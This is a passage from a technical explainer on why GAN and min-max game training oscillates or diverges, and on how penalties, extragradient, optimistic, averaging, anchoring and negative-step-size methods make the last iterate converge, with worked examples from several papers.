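Unrolling is meant to restore the intended order. Before each generator step, the algorithm simulates the discriminator's next $K$ steps and differentiates through them, so the generator's gradient includes the discriminator's likely reaction. If the generator starts to collapse onto one point, the simulated discriminator lowers its rating of that point, and the generator's loss rises.

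The game $xy$ illustrates the effect. With one simulated step by the maximising player, the minimising player's loss becomes $x(y+\eta x)=xy+\eta x^2$, and the added term supplies curvature that the original game lacks. Under simultaneous play, the squared distance from the equilibrium then shrinks, multiplied by an average factor of $1-\eta^2$ per step, whereas without the simulated step it grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$.

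With ten simulated steps, the GAN on the ring spread its output across all eight clusters and converged. A harder test used images that each combined three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. Ten simulated steps raised the average number of combinations covered from 31 to 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and from 628 to 817 when it was half the generator's size. With the half-size discriminator, a single simulated step gave no improvement, covering about 524 combinations.

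In principle, an engineer could simulate the discriminator's training all the way to its optimum, so that the generator follows its true $\min_G\max_D$ loss. But Arjovsky and Bottou found that the generator's gradient vanishes when the discriminator is optimal, so a more faithful solution to mode collapse can bring back vanishing gradients. Unrolling for a few steps is a compromise between the two problems.

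### A GAN with two parameters

Neither vanishing gradients nor mode collapse explains why a GAN might leave a good solution that it has already reached. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, answer this with an example called the Dirac-GAN. Every real item is the number 0, the generator always outputs $\theta$, and the discriminator gives $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score again means "more likely fake". The generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

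$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0),$$

where the choice $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$ gives the original GAN loss. In continuous time, $\theta$ changes at the rate $-f'(\psi\theta)\psi$ and $\psi$ at the rate $f'(\psi\theta)\theta$. The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the generator is right and the discriminator is flat.

Mescheder and colleagues take derivatives of the direction in which the players move, so their matrix is the negative of the game Jacobian, and convergence requires eigenvalues with negative real parts. At the equilibrium, the matrix is

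$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-f'(0)\\ f'(0)&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\pm f'(0)i$. For the original loss, $f'(0)=\tfrac12$, so the Dirac-GAN is locally the game $xy$ at half speed, and gradient play circles or spirals outward just as it does there.

To see why the parameters circle, suppose the generator starts at $\theta=1$. The discriminator learns that larger numbers are fake, so $\psi$ rises and the generator moves left. When $\theta$ reaches 0, $\psi$ is at its largest, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then takes time to reverse its slope, and the same thing happens on the other side. Taking several discriminator steps for each generator step doesn't stop this, because at $\theta=0$ the real and generated items get the same score whatever the slope is, so the extra steps don't flatten it.

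A larger GAN can have the same problem in many directions at once. Suppose the real data are greyscale photographs stored in a colour format, and the generator already reproduces them perfectly. The discriminator might still give higher fake scores to redder images. This doesn't increase its loss, because no real or generated image has any tint. But its gradient pushes the generator towards blue-green, away from the correct images.

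This can't happen in the same way if the data spread out in every direction. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) proved that, under some further assumptions, GAN training converges locally when the data and generator distributions both have densities. Image data probably don't satisfy that condition. If the data do have a density but lie very close to a thin sheet, the eigenvalues have negative real parts that are almost zero, so training may need impractically small steps.

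The non-saturating loss helps slightly in the Dirac-GAN. In continuous time, the distance from the equilibrium falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, so the elapsed time must quadruple for the distance to halve. Simultaneous steps of any fixed size still move away from the equilibrium, because the eigenvalues there remain $\pm f'(0)i$.

### Penalising the discriminator's slope

If circling comes from a discriminator with no reason to become flat, an engineer can supply the reason. The $R_1$ penalty subtracts

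$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

from the discriminator's objective. It penalises steep changes in the score around real items, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. In the greyscale example, it penalises the slope in the direction of a red tint even though no image has one. The $R_2$ penalty does the same around generated items.

In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's slope is $\psi$, so both penalties become $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. This adds $-\gamma$ to the bottom-right entry of the matrix, and the eigenvalues become

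$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}.$$

For every positive $\gamma$, both eigenvalues have negative real parts, so simultaneous and alternating steps converge locally if the learning rate is small enough. The penalty doesn't move the equilibrium, because the discriminator is flat there and so the penalty is zero.

Strengthening the penalty speeds convergence only up to a point. With $f'(0)=\tfrac12$ and a penalty weight of $\gamma=0.1$, the eigenvalues are about $-0.05\pm0.497i$, and the parameters spiral slowly inward. At $\gamma=1$, both eigenvalues are $-0.5$ and the rotation disappears. At $\gamma=10$, they are about $-0.025$ and $-9.97$. The discriminator is so close to flat that the generator receives almost no gradient, and the slower direction contracts half as fast as at $\gamma=0.1$.

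$R_1$ is closely related to instance noise, which adds noise to both real and generated items before the discriminator scores them. Arjovsky and Bottou recommended it because noise makes the two distributions overlap. Mescheder and colleagues show that it also damps the rotation. With the original loss, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives the same eigenvalues in the Dirac-GAN as an $R_1$ penalty with $\gamma=\sigma^2/2$. An advantage of the penalty is that the generator still trains on clean data.

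For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with $R_1$ or $R_2$ converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. They assume that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator at equilibrium outputs zero on and around the data, and that the discriminator can detect any small error by the generator. They also assume exact gradients and leave the effect of finite samples to future work. Many settings of the weights can represent the same network function, so the theorem guarantees convergence to a set of equivalent equilibria rather than to a particular one.

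Their experiments support the penalty much more strongly for images than for two-dimensional data. On the two-dimensional data, where they could estimate the distance between the real and generated distributions, $R_1$ and $R_2$ did only slightly better than training without a penalty. On their harder image datasets, training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse, while training with $R_1$ remained stable, even for faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels and for all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

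The same paper may explain why the difference on small problems was modest. It identifies other kinds of stable equilibrium that an unpenalised GAN may have, in which the discriminator need not be flat around the data. The Dirac-GAN therefore shows that unpenalised training can fail, not that it always will. Nobody had established when these other equilibria exist for complicated data.

### Why a better distance doesn't guarantee convergence

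The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) addresses vanishing gradients by replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. In the example with a real item at 0 and a generated one at $\theta$, the distance is $|\theta|$, so it falls steadily as the generator approaches the data. Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed it as a softer measure of difference for this reason.

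To estimate the Wasserstein distance, the discriminator maximises the difference between its average scores on generated and real items while keeping its slope below a fixed limit. In the Dirac-GAN, this means maximising $\psi\theta$ with $\psi$ between $-1$ and $1$. Within those limits, this is exactly the game with payoff $xy$. Mescheder and colleagues prove that WGAN training generally does not converge on the Dirac-GAN when the learning rate and the number of discriminator steps per generator step are fixed.

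If the discriminator reached its optimum before every generator step, the generator would descend $|\theta|$ and could get to within one step of zero. But the optimal discriminator jumps from $\psi=-1$ to $\psi=1$ as $\theta$ crosses zero, and a few gradient steps cannot move $\psi$ that far. The Wasserstein distance improves the loss that the generator would face against an optimal discriminator, which real training doesn't have.

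WGAN-GP replaces the hard limit on the slope with a gradient penalty. This penalty asks for a slope of a fixed positive size $g_0$, usually 1, whereas $R_1$ asks for a slope of zero. In the Dirac-GAN it equals

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}(|\psi|-g_0)^2.$$

At the equilibrium, $\psi$ should be zero, but the penalty pushes it towards $g_0$ or $-g_0$. However close the pair comes to it, the next step with learning rate $h$ still changes $\psi$ by about $h\gamma g_0$, so the pair can't converge. Mescheder and colleagues add that keeping the discriminator exactly optimal, or using a suitable pair of learning rates, might still make both methods converge.

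A zero-centred penalty has an advantage over both methods even when the discriminator responds optimally. With the payoff $\psi\theta$ and the penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, the discriminator's best response is $\psi=\theta/\gamma$, which varies smoothly with $\theta$. The generator's resulting loss is $\theta^2/(2\gamma)$, which is smooth and has its minimum at the correct answer, $\theta=0$. Against the Wasserstein discriminator the loss would be V-shaped, and against the original one it would be flat everywhere except at zero.

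WGAN-GP fails to converge in the Dirac-GAN, but people have used it successfully on images, and Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain why. A GAN may stay close enough to its equilibrium as it orbits to keep producing good images.

### Tools that change the game, the dynamics or the reported model

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), by Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, introduced a way to limit the discriminator's slope through its weights. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so the network's score can't change faster than a fixed rate. This changes the game by restricting the available discriminators, but it doesn't push the slope towards zero. In the Dirac-GAN, where the discriminator has only one weight, normalisation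 would turn every nonzero $\psi$ into $1$ or $-1$ and so exclude the flat discriminator. A deep network has more freedom and can still be flat near the data.

Other methods change how the players update their parameters, without changing the game itself. The two-time-scale rule of Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gives the discriminator and generator different learning rates, and its convergence theorem requires the best discriminator to vary continuously with the generator. The Dirac-GAN violates this condition because, unless $\theta=0$, a steeper slope is always slightly better, so no best discriminator exists. Mescheder and colleagues tried the two-rate rule on the Dirac-GAN and found that it didn't help. Adding $R_1$ restores a unique best discriminator that varies continuously with $\theta$, so the penalty can satisfy this condition. Optimistic and extragradient optimisers also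 change the updates.

Weight averaging changes only which generator the engineer reports at the end, not the game or the training. Most GAN work uses an exponential moving average, in which older weights count for less and less. Suppose the Dirac-GAN circles close to its equilibrium under alternating steps with a learning rate of 0.1, turning by about 0.05 radians per round. If the average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each round, its distance from the equilibrium eventually stays within about 2% of the orbit's radius. The generator in training still circles as widely as before, which would be visible if the engineer switched off the averaging.

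| Tool | What it changes | What happens in the Dirac-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating loss | The game: the generator's objective | Converges very slowly in continuous time; simultaneous steps still diverge |
| Unrolling | The dynamics: the generator anticipates the discriminator's next steps | Converges locally with small steps |
| Wasserstein loss | The game: the payoff and the permitted slopes | Does not generally converge |
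| WGAN-GP | The game: the discriminator aims for a positive slope | Keeps taking large steps near the equilibrium |
| $R_1$, $R_2$ | The game: the discriminator aims for a slope of zero | Converges locally with small steps |
| Instance noise | The game: the data that the discriminator scores | Converges locally with small steps |
| Spectral normalisation | The game: the discriminators available | Excludes the flat discriminator |
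| Two learning rates | The dynamics | Does not help |
| Weight averaging | Only the reported generator | The average settles near zero while training circles |

### R3GAN and the limits of a local proof

By the early 2020s, the leading GANs combined an $R_1$ penalty with a long list of tricks whose effects nobody fully understood. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, asked how many of them a GAN would still need if it had a better loss. Their answer, R3GAN, combines $R_1$ and $R_2$ with a relativistic loss, which compares generated items with real ones in pairs:

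$$\mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z))-D(x)\big)\big].$$

In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator separates real from generated items with a single threshold on its score, and the generator can do well by pushing all its items just past that threshold, however similar they are. The relativistic loss compares each generated item with a real one, which in effect puts a separate threshold near each real item. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who found that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima and that the relativistic loss has none that correspond to missing modes. This guarantees that a route to the right answer exists along which the loss never rises, but not that gradient descent will find it.

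In the Dirac-GAN, the relativistic loss is $f(\psi\theta)$, which differs from the ordinary loss only by a constant. The gradients are therefore identical, and $\theta$ and $\psi$ circle as before. To fix this, Huang and colleagues add the gradient penalties and extend the local convergence proof to the relativistic loss. According to their theorem, either $R_1$ or $R_2$ is enough for local convergence.

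In their experiments, local convergence wasn't enough to keep training stable. They trained a small network on the dataset of 1,000 three-digit combinations, and with $R_1$ alone, training diverged early under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.1 and 100 didn't help. With both penalties, training was stable under both losses, and the ordinary loss covered 693 of the 1,000 combinations while the relativistic loss covered all of them.

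These failures don't contradict the theorem, which only covers weights already close to an equilibrium. Early in training, generated items look nothing like real ones, so a penalty on the slope around real items does little to control the slope around generated ones, which exploded in the failed runs. $R_2$ controls that slope directly. Near the equilibrium, real and generated items coincide, so one penalty is enough in the proof.

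The theorem also doesn't give the size of the region from which training converges, or any reason why a randomly initialised network should enter it. And it covers plain gradient steps, whereas R3GAN uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Local convergence is still a useful test, because a method that can't converge to an equilibrium from nearby is unlikely to find one from far away. But passing it is little evidence about the early part of training, where these runs failed.

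R3GAN's image scores use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a pretrained classifier extracts from real and generated images; lower scores are better. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2020, and changed it in stages, training each version for the same limited time on photographs of faces. StyleGAN2 scored 7.52. Removing its tricks raised the score to 12.46, the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modernising the networks lowered it to 7.05. So the loss directly accounts for only about 0.8 points of the 5.4-point improvement after the tricks were removed. Huang and colleagues argue that its main contribution was to make training stable enough for the newer networks.

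With full training, R3GAN scored 2.75 on faces at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 by 64, it scored 2.09 with a single pass through its network. EDM, a diffusion model that generates an image by removing noise step by step, scored 2.23 with 79 passes. Huang and colleagues didn't test R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on generating images from text.

None of these scores measures the distance from equilibrium, and a low FID doesn't establish that the two networks' weights stopped changing. R3GAN also inherited StyleGAN2's weight-averaging settings, so the scores presumably describe an averaged generator, not the last iterate. The 1,000-combination test does show that the combined loss prevents both divergence and mode collapse in that setting.

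### Adversarial flow models

By the mid-2020s, many image generators used adversarial training only as a final refinement stage. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, instead used it to train models from scratch, and reported that the usual method diverged with a standard transformer (the kind of network behind most language models). They attribute much of the difficulty to the fact that many different generators can be equally correct, a problem that neither $R_1$ nor the relativistic loss addresses.

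Suppose both the noise and the real data follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The generator $G(z)=z$ reproduces the data perfectly, and so does $G(z)=-z$. Both have the same adversarial loss, because the loss depends only on the overall distribution of the output, not on which noise input produced which item. With more dimensions, there are infinitely many correct generators. The local convergence theorem shows that a GAN can approach this set of solutions, but nothing in the loss keeps it at any one of them, so random variation between training batches could plausibly keep it moving along the set.

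Adversarial flow models add a second term to the generator's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac1n\|G(z)-z\|^2\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of values in each item. The term charges the generator for moving its noise input a long way. For bell-curve noise, a result called Brenier's theorem says that exactly one mapping from noise to data has the lowest total cost, so the generator now has a single target. In the example above, that target is $G(z)=z$. On simple one-dimensional data, Lin and colleagues found that their generator learned the same mapping from different random starting points, while ordinary GANs learned different ones.

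The extra term also changes the equilibrium, because it rewards the generator for returning its noise unchanged, which conflicts with matching the data. If $\lambda$ is too large, the generator simply returns its noise, and if $\lambda$ is too small, training can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Lin and colleagues therefore start with a larger $\lambda$ and reduce it during training. They keep the relativistic loss and both gradient penalties, which they estimate by adding a little noise to items and measuring how much the discriminator's score changes.

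On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, their model achieved an FID of 2.38 with one pass through a standard transformer, and deeper versions reached 2.08 and 1.94. These results support the method as a whole, but they are less direct evidence that wandering causes instability, since a term that pulls the generator towards a fixed target might stabilise training for other reasons.

Lin and colleagues also describe a design that reintroduces the instability. The discriminator is shown the noise $z$ along with the generated item so that it can judge whether the two belong together. During training, each real item comes with an independently drawn $z$, so the discriminator learns that any noise input can accompany any real item. The generator is deterministic and produces only one item for each $z$, so it can never match that pattern. They warn that training will oscillate or diverge because the players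 have no solution to converge to.

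## Can a different update rule make the latest weights converge?

Simultaneous steps on $xy$ spiral outward because each player follows the gradient at the point it is leaving, which is out of date by the time the step ends. The *proximal point method* uses the gradient at the point where the step lands. If $w$ holds both players' weights and $\xi(w)$ is their joint gradient, as before, the update is

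$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\xi(w_{t+1}).$$

In the game $xy$, this means that $x_t=x_{t+1}+\eta y_{t+1}$ and $y_t=y_{t+1}-\eta x_{t+1}$. Squaring both equations and adding them gives

$$x_t^2+y_t^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2).$$

A plain step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$, and a proximal step divides it by the same factor. With $\eta=0.1$, 100 proximal steps shrink the distance to about 61% of its starting value.

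A similar calculation covers every monotone game. If the joint gradient is zero at an equilibrium $w^*$, then

$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2=\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2+2\eta\,\xi(w_{t+1})\cdot(w_{t+1}-w^*)+\eta^2\|\xi(w_{t+1})\|^2.$$

In a monotone game the middle term is never negative, so the distance falls at every step until the gradient is zero, whatever the step size. But $w_{t+1}$ appears on both sides of the update, so finding it requires solving an equation in all the weights of both networks, which is itself a training problem.

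### Two affordable approximations

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, guesses the landing point. It takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the starting point:

$$w'_t=w_t-\eta\,\xi(w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\xi(w'_t).$$

In the matching pennies example, with $p=0.8$, $q=0.6$ and a step size of 0.1, the trial step goes to $(0.84, 0.48)$, the same point that plain simultaneous play reached. Odd favours tails at that point, so Even's gradient points towards tails. The actual update therefore moves Even from 0.8 to 0.792, and it moves Odd from 0.6 to 0.464. The distance from $(0.5, 0.5)$ falls from 0.316 to 0.294, whereas the plain step increased it to 0.341.

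In the game $xy$, an extragradient step takes $x$ to $(1-\eta^2)x-\eta y$ and $y$ to $(1-\eta^2)y+\eta x$. It therefore multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by

$$(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2=1-\eta^2+\eta^4.$$

The series for the proximal factor, $1/(1+\eta^2)$, begins with the same three terms, so the two methods give almost the same result at $\eta=0.1$, where 100 extragradient steps also shrink the distance to about 61% of its starting value. But the proximal method converges with any step size, while extragradient converges on $xy$ only when $\eta$ is below 1. At $\eta=1$ the pair circles forever, and above 1 it spirals outward.

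Near an equilibrium, an extragradient step changes a small deviation $\delta$ to about $(I-\eta J+\eta^2J^2)\delta$, where $J$ is the game Jacobian. For pure rotation, $J$ has an eigenvalue $i\sigma$, so the $\eta^2J^2$ term contributes $-\eta^2\sigma^2$. This pulls play inward at a rate that depends on how fast it rotates. Extragradient also converges in some general-sum games. When the players minimise $xy$ and $-\tfrac12xy$, simultaneous gradient steps spiral outward, but extragradient steps converge if they are small enough.

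Extragradient needs two gradient computations per step, which doubles the cost of training. The optimistic gradient method avoids this by predicting the next gradient from the last two. If the gradient has just changed by $\xi(w_t)-\xi(w_{t-1})$, the method assumes that it will change by the same amount again:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\big[\xi(w_t)+\big(\xi(w_t)-\xi(w_{t-1})\big)\big].$$

In the game $xy$ with $\eta=0.1$, 100 optimistic steps shrink the distance to the equilibrium to about 60% of its starting value. They take 100 gradient computations, while 100 extragradient steps take 200. Zhang and Yu derive exact convergence conditions for bilinear games, which for the optimistic method in this game reduce to $\eta<1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58. They credit Mokhtari and colleagues with observing in 2019 that the optimistic method and extragradient both approximate the proximal point method when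 steps are small.

The optimistic method is older than GANs. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, recounts that Popov published it in 1980 with a proof that its last iterate converges in every smooth convex-concave game that has an equilibrium. The proof holds even when the players' strategies are constrained, and requires only a fixed step size below $1/(3L)$, where $L$ bounds how fast the joint gradient can change. Few people knew of this result when Daskalakis and colleagues rediscovered the method for GANs in 2018 and proved the weaker result that in bilinear games the last iterate gets close to an equilibrium.

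### How fast the last iterate converges

In bilinear games without limits on the strategies, and in smooth games that are strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$, extragradient and optimistic steps converge at a linear rate, meaning that they cut the distance from equilibrium by at least a fixed fraction per step on average. The guarantee is much weaker in general convex-concave games. Cai and colleagues report that after $T$ steps the last iterate's duality gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$ for both methods, and that lower bounds by Golowich and colleagues (2020) rule out a faster rate. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng proved the upper bound in 2022, as did Gorbunov and colleagues. The average strategy converges faster, at order $1/T$. Kim and Bailey (2025), in *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, give this discrepancy as a reason to look for faster methods.

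It may seem odd that bilinear games have a linear rate when the bound for the wider class is so slow. The reason is that the linear rate depends on the game, and can be arbitrarily poor. Suppose a game consists of many separate copies of $xy$, each multiplied by its own strength $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. The duality gap is no use for measuring progress here, because without limits on the strategies it is infinite everywhere except at the equilibrium, so take the length of the gradient instead. In a copy that starts at distance 1, the gradient after $T$ extragradient steps has length of about

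$$\sigma e^{-\eta^2\sigma^2T/2}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $T=10{,}000$, a copy with $\sigma=1$ has converged almost perfectly. A copy with $\sigma=0.01$ has made little progress, but its gradient was tiny to begin with. The copy with $\sigma=0.1$ has the largest remaining gradient, with length 0.06. In general, the remaining gradient is largest at $\sigma=1/(\eta\sqrt T)$, where it is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Averaging works much better for these slow copies because positions on opposite sides of a circle cancel. The gradient at the average position is at most $2/(\eta T)$, or 0.002, in every copy.

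For any one game, the linear rate eventually gives the tighter bound. But a pair of large networks plausibly has many directions in which the players interact only weakly, so the slower bound may be more realistic.

Anchoring closes the gap between the last iterate and the average. After each step, it also pulls the weights back towards their starting point $w_0$, by a fraction that shrinks roughly as $1/t$. Yoon and Ryu combined this with extragradient in 2021 and obtained a $1/T$ rate for the last iterate, which is the best order that any method using only gradients can guarantee. The pull helps even though the starting point is arbitrary. In a weakly coupled copy of $xy$, it stops the pair from circling widely. The pair settles where the pull, about $1/t$, balances the rotation, which is $\eta\sigma$ times the distance from the equilibrium. The gradient there has length about $1/(\eta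 t)$, whatever the value of $\sigma$, and goes to zero as the anchor weakens.

### Multiplicative weights and forgetting

In matrix games, players often use multiplicative weights instead of gradient steps on their probabilities. The optimistic version counts the latest payoff twice. Player 1's probability of action $i$ at step $t$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_{k<t}u_k(i)+u_{t-1}(i)\Big]\Big),$$

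where $u_k(i)$ is the payoff that action $i$ would have earned at step $k$. This rule has excellent regret bounds, and its average strategies converge at a rate of order $1/T$. Its last iterate can be extremely slow. Cai, Farina and colleagues showed in 2024 that, however many steps one allows, there is a simple matrix game in which the duality gap is still above a fixed constant.

The slowness comes from summing all past payoffs. Suppose action A has earned 50 more than action B in total. With $\eta=0.1$, the player chooses A about 148 times as often as B. Now suppose the opponent changes strategy, so that B earns 0.01 more than A at every step. The player needs about 5,000 steps to erase A's lead and play both actions equally often, and would need 10,000 if the lead were 100. Counting the latest payoff twice barely helps, because it reduces A's lead by only 0.01.

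An optimistic gradient player in the same position starts moving towards B almost at once. Once B's probability reaches zero, further losses by B can't push it any lower. The player therefore gets back to equal probabilities in about 1,000 steps, however large A's lead became. Cai, Farina and colleagues call a rule *forgetful* if it discards old payoffs in this way, and show that a large family of rules that aren't forgetful can be slow.

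Until 2026, nobody had proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges, even slowly, in general convex-concave games. Orabona explains that the optimistic gradient method slows down only when it is approaching an equilibrium, but multiplicative weights can also slow down because a probability is close to zero, since multiplying 0.0001 by 1.1 changes it very little. He shows that play can't end up at such a point unless the rarely used actions are no better than the ones in use. The last iterate therefore converges to an equilibrium for any step size below $1/(3L)$, even if the game has several equilibria. He found the key argument with the help of ChatGPT. The theorem gives no rate, so it is consistent with the 2024 result.

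Using two step sizes may make the rule more forgetful. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, study an extragradient version of multiplicative weights with a very large trial step and a small real one. The trial step takes each player almost to its best response against the opponent's current strategy, so a reversal in the payoffs affects the next update. They prove a geometric convergence rate that depends on the game, but they need a unique equilibrium to extend it to the exact solution. In their experiments, the method matched the optimistic gradient method and sometimes beat it. They also found signs that the method is forgetful, but did not prove it. Unlike ordinary multiplicative weights, the rule doesn't guarantee low regret against an arbitrary opponent.

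### Making the average the strategy that players use

Since averages converge quickly, Cai and colleagues convert them into last iterates. Each player runs a learning rule in private, which produces a strategy $\hat y_t$ at each step, but actually plays the average of all the private strategies so far, $\bar y_t$. The rule needs to know the payoffs against the opponent's private strategy, which the player never sees. In a matrix game with payoff matrix $M$, however, the payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so

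$$M\hat y_t=t\,M\bar y_t-(t-1)\,M\bar y_{t-1}.$$

The player can compute both terms on the right from observed payoffs. The private rules therefore update exactly as they would if their strategies were played directly against each other, and each player uses the average of the strategies its private rule has produced. Applying the conversion to optimistic multiplicative weights gives a last-iterate duality gap of order $(\log d)/T$, where $d$ is the number of actions. This dependence on $d$ is exponentially better than in earlier results with a $1/T$ rate.

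The guarantee holds at every step, which rules out the trivial solution in which the players cycle for $T-1$ steps and switch to the average at step $T$.

The conversion is hard to apply to neural networks for two reasons. Averaging the weights doesn't work, so the players would have to store old networks or train a new one to imitate the mixture. The formula also multiplies the observed payoffs, including any error in them, by $t$. If each player sees only the payoff of the action it took, Cai and colleagues have to estimate the payoffs differently, and convergence slows to a rate of about $1/T^{1/5}$.

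Kim and Bailey avoid the need for convergence altogether. They use the quantity that alternating play conserves, which for the game $(x-a)(y-b)$ is

$$(x-a)^2+(y-b)^2-\eta(x-a)(y-b).$$

Subtracting its values at two successive steps cancels the squares and products of the unknowns $a$ and $b$, leaving a linear equation. Two such equations are usually enough to solve for the centre of the orbit. In larger games, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of unknowns. The method works with any step size, but it requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy and an equilibrium that doesn't lie on the boundary, so it cannot find the equilibrium of two neural networks from their orbit.

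### Harmonic games

The last iterate can converge even when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) studies games with any number of players. In a harmonic game, the payoff changes from all possible single-player switches at any given combination of actions add up to zero once multiplied by suitable positive weights. Matching pennies is harmonic. When both coins show heads, for example, Even would lose 2 by switching and Odd would gain 2. Every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions is also harmonic. Other harmonic games are not constant-sum, and many are not monotone.

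For these games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that optimistic and extragradient versions of follow the regularised leader, which correct for the next gradient, converge to a Nash equilibrium at a linear rate. The proof assumes a mild condition on the game, which always holds when the players interact only in pairs. In that case, they also prove that the ordinary version, which lacks this correction, moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate. If there are several equilibria, the starting point determines which one the players reach.

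A harmonic game with any real choices can't have a strict equilibrium in which nobody randomises. At such an equilibrium, every deviation would lower the payoff of the player who made it, so the changes couldn't add up to zero, as they must in a harmonic game. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the honest behaviour we want from a debater or a prover is a strict equilibrium of this kind.

### Steps in the wrong direction

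All of these methods add something to gradient descent-ascent. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, change only the step sizes, and let some of them be negative. In the simplest version, both players first step downhill on the shared payoff $f$, although one of them wants to maximise it. Then both step uphill. On $xy$ with step size $h$, the pair moves from $(x,y)$ to

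$$x_1=x-hy,\qquad y_1=y-hx,$$

and then to

$$x_2=x_1+hy_1=(1-h^2)x,\qquad y_2=y_1+hx_1=(1-h^2)y.$$

Together, the two steps move the weights straight towards the equilibrium, with no rotation. At $h=1$ they reach it exactly. No single $h$ can do this in a game with many different singular values, but varying $h$ from one pair of steps to the next gives the fastest worst-case convergence possible on bilinear games for any method that uses only gradients.

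The two steps don't cancel because the gradient changes between them. Shugart and Altschuler compare this to parallel parking, where a driver moves forward and back at slightly different angles to shift the car sideways. In the game, the net movement from the two steps reduces the length of the gradient. For bilinear games, each pair of steps equals one step of gradient descent on $\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2$, which the two players lower together.

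If only the step sizes change, some must be negative for the latest weights to converge. With step sizes $\alpha$ for $x$ and $\beta$ for $y$, one simultaneous step on $xy$ multiplies the area of any region of starting points by $1+\alpha\beta$. Unless one step size is negative, this factor is at least 1, so the region can't shrink to a point. Even with negative steps, the weights don't converge if the step sizes are constant or if the two players' step sizes are always equal.

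When gradients are not linear, the simplest schedule can fail. Suppose that $f$ depends only on $x$, and equals $x^2/2$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $|x|-\tfrac12$ outside. A minimising player at $x=5$ has a gradient of 1 and moves to $5-h$. The gradient there is also 1, so the backward step returns the player to 5, and this repeats forever. To fix this, Shugart and Altschuler toss a coin before each pair of steps to decide which player takes a single forward step while the other goes backward and then forward. On average, a pair of steps combines half a plain step with a movement that reduces the length of the gradient.

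This schedule works in every smooth convex-concave game that has an equilibrium, provided $h$ is below $1/(3L)$, but the guarantee covers only the *best* iterate, the one with the smallest gradient. Whether the last iterate also converges is an open question. If $f$ is strongly convex and strongly concave, the last iterate converges quickly. In the earlier example with $L=100\mu$, plain simultaneous steps were guaranteed to halve the distance from equilibrium within about 14,000 steps, while this schedule is guaranteed to do so within about 830.

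Shugart and Altschuler collect the known rates. The table gives them as the number of steps, up to a constant factor, needed to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium (first two columns of results) or to reach a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ (last column). Here $k=L/\mu$, and $r$ is the ratio of a bilinear game's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one.

| Update rule | Bilinear | Strongly convex-concave | Any smooth convex-concave |
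|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Does not converge | $k^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Can fail |
| Alternating | Does not converge | $k^{1.5}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Can fail |
| Extragradient or optimistic | $r^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Anchored extragradient | Same as last column | Same as last column | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Negative step sizes | $r\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$, best iterate only |

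Momentum adds part of the previous movement to each new step, or subtracts it if the momentum is negative. Zhang and Yu prove that no choice of momentum makes simultaneous steps converge on a bilinear game, and that alternating steps converge only if at least one player's momentum is negative. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (2026) examines whether negative momentum works in all convex-concave games, which earlier research had left open.

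### What noise does to these methods

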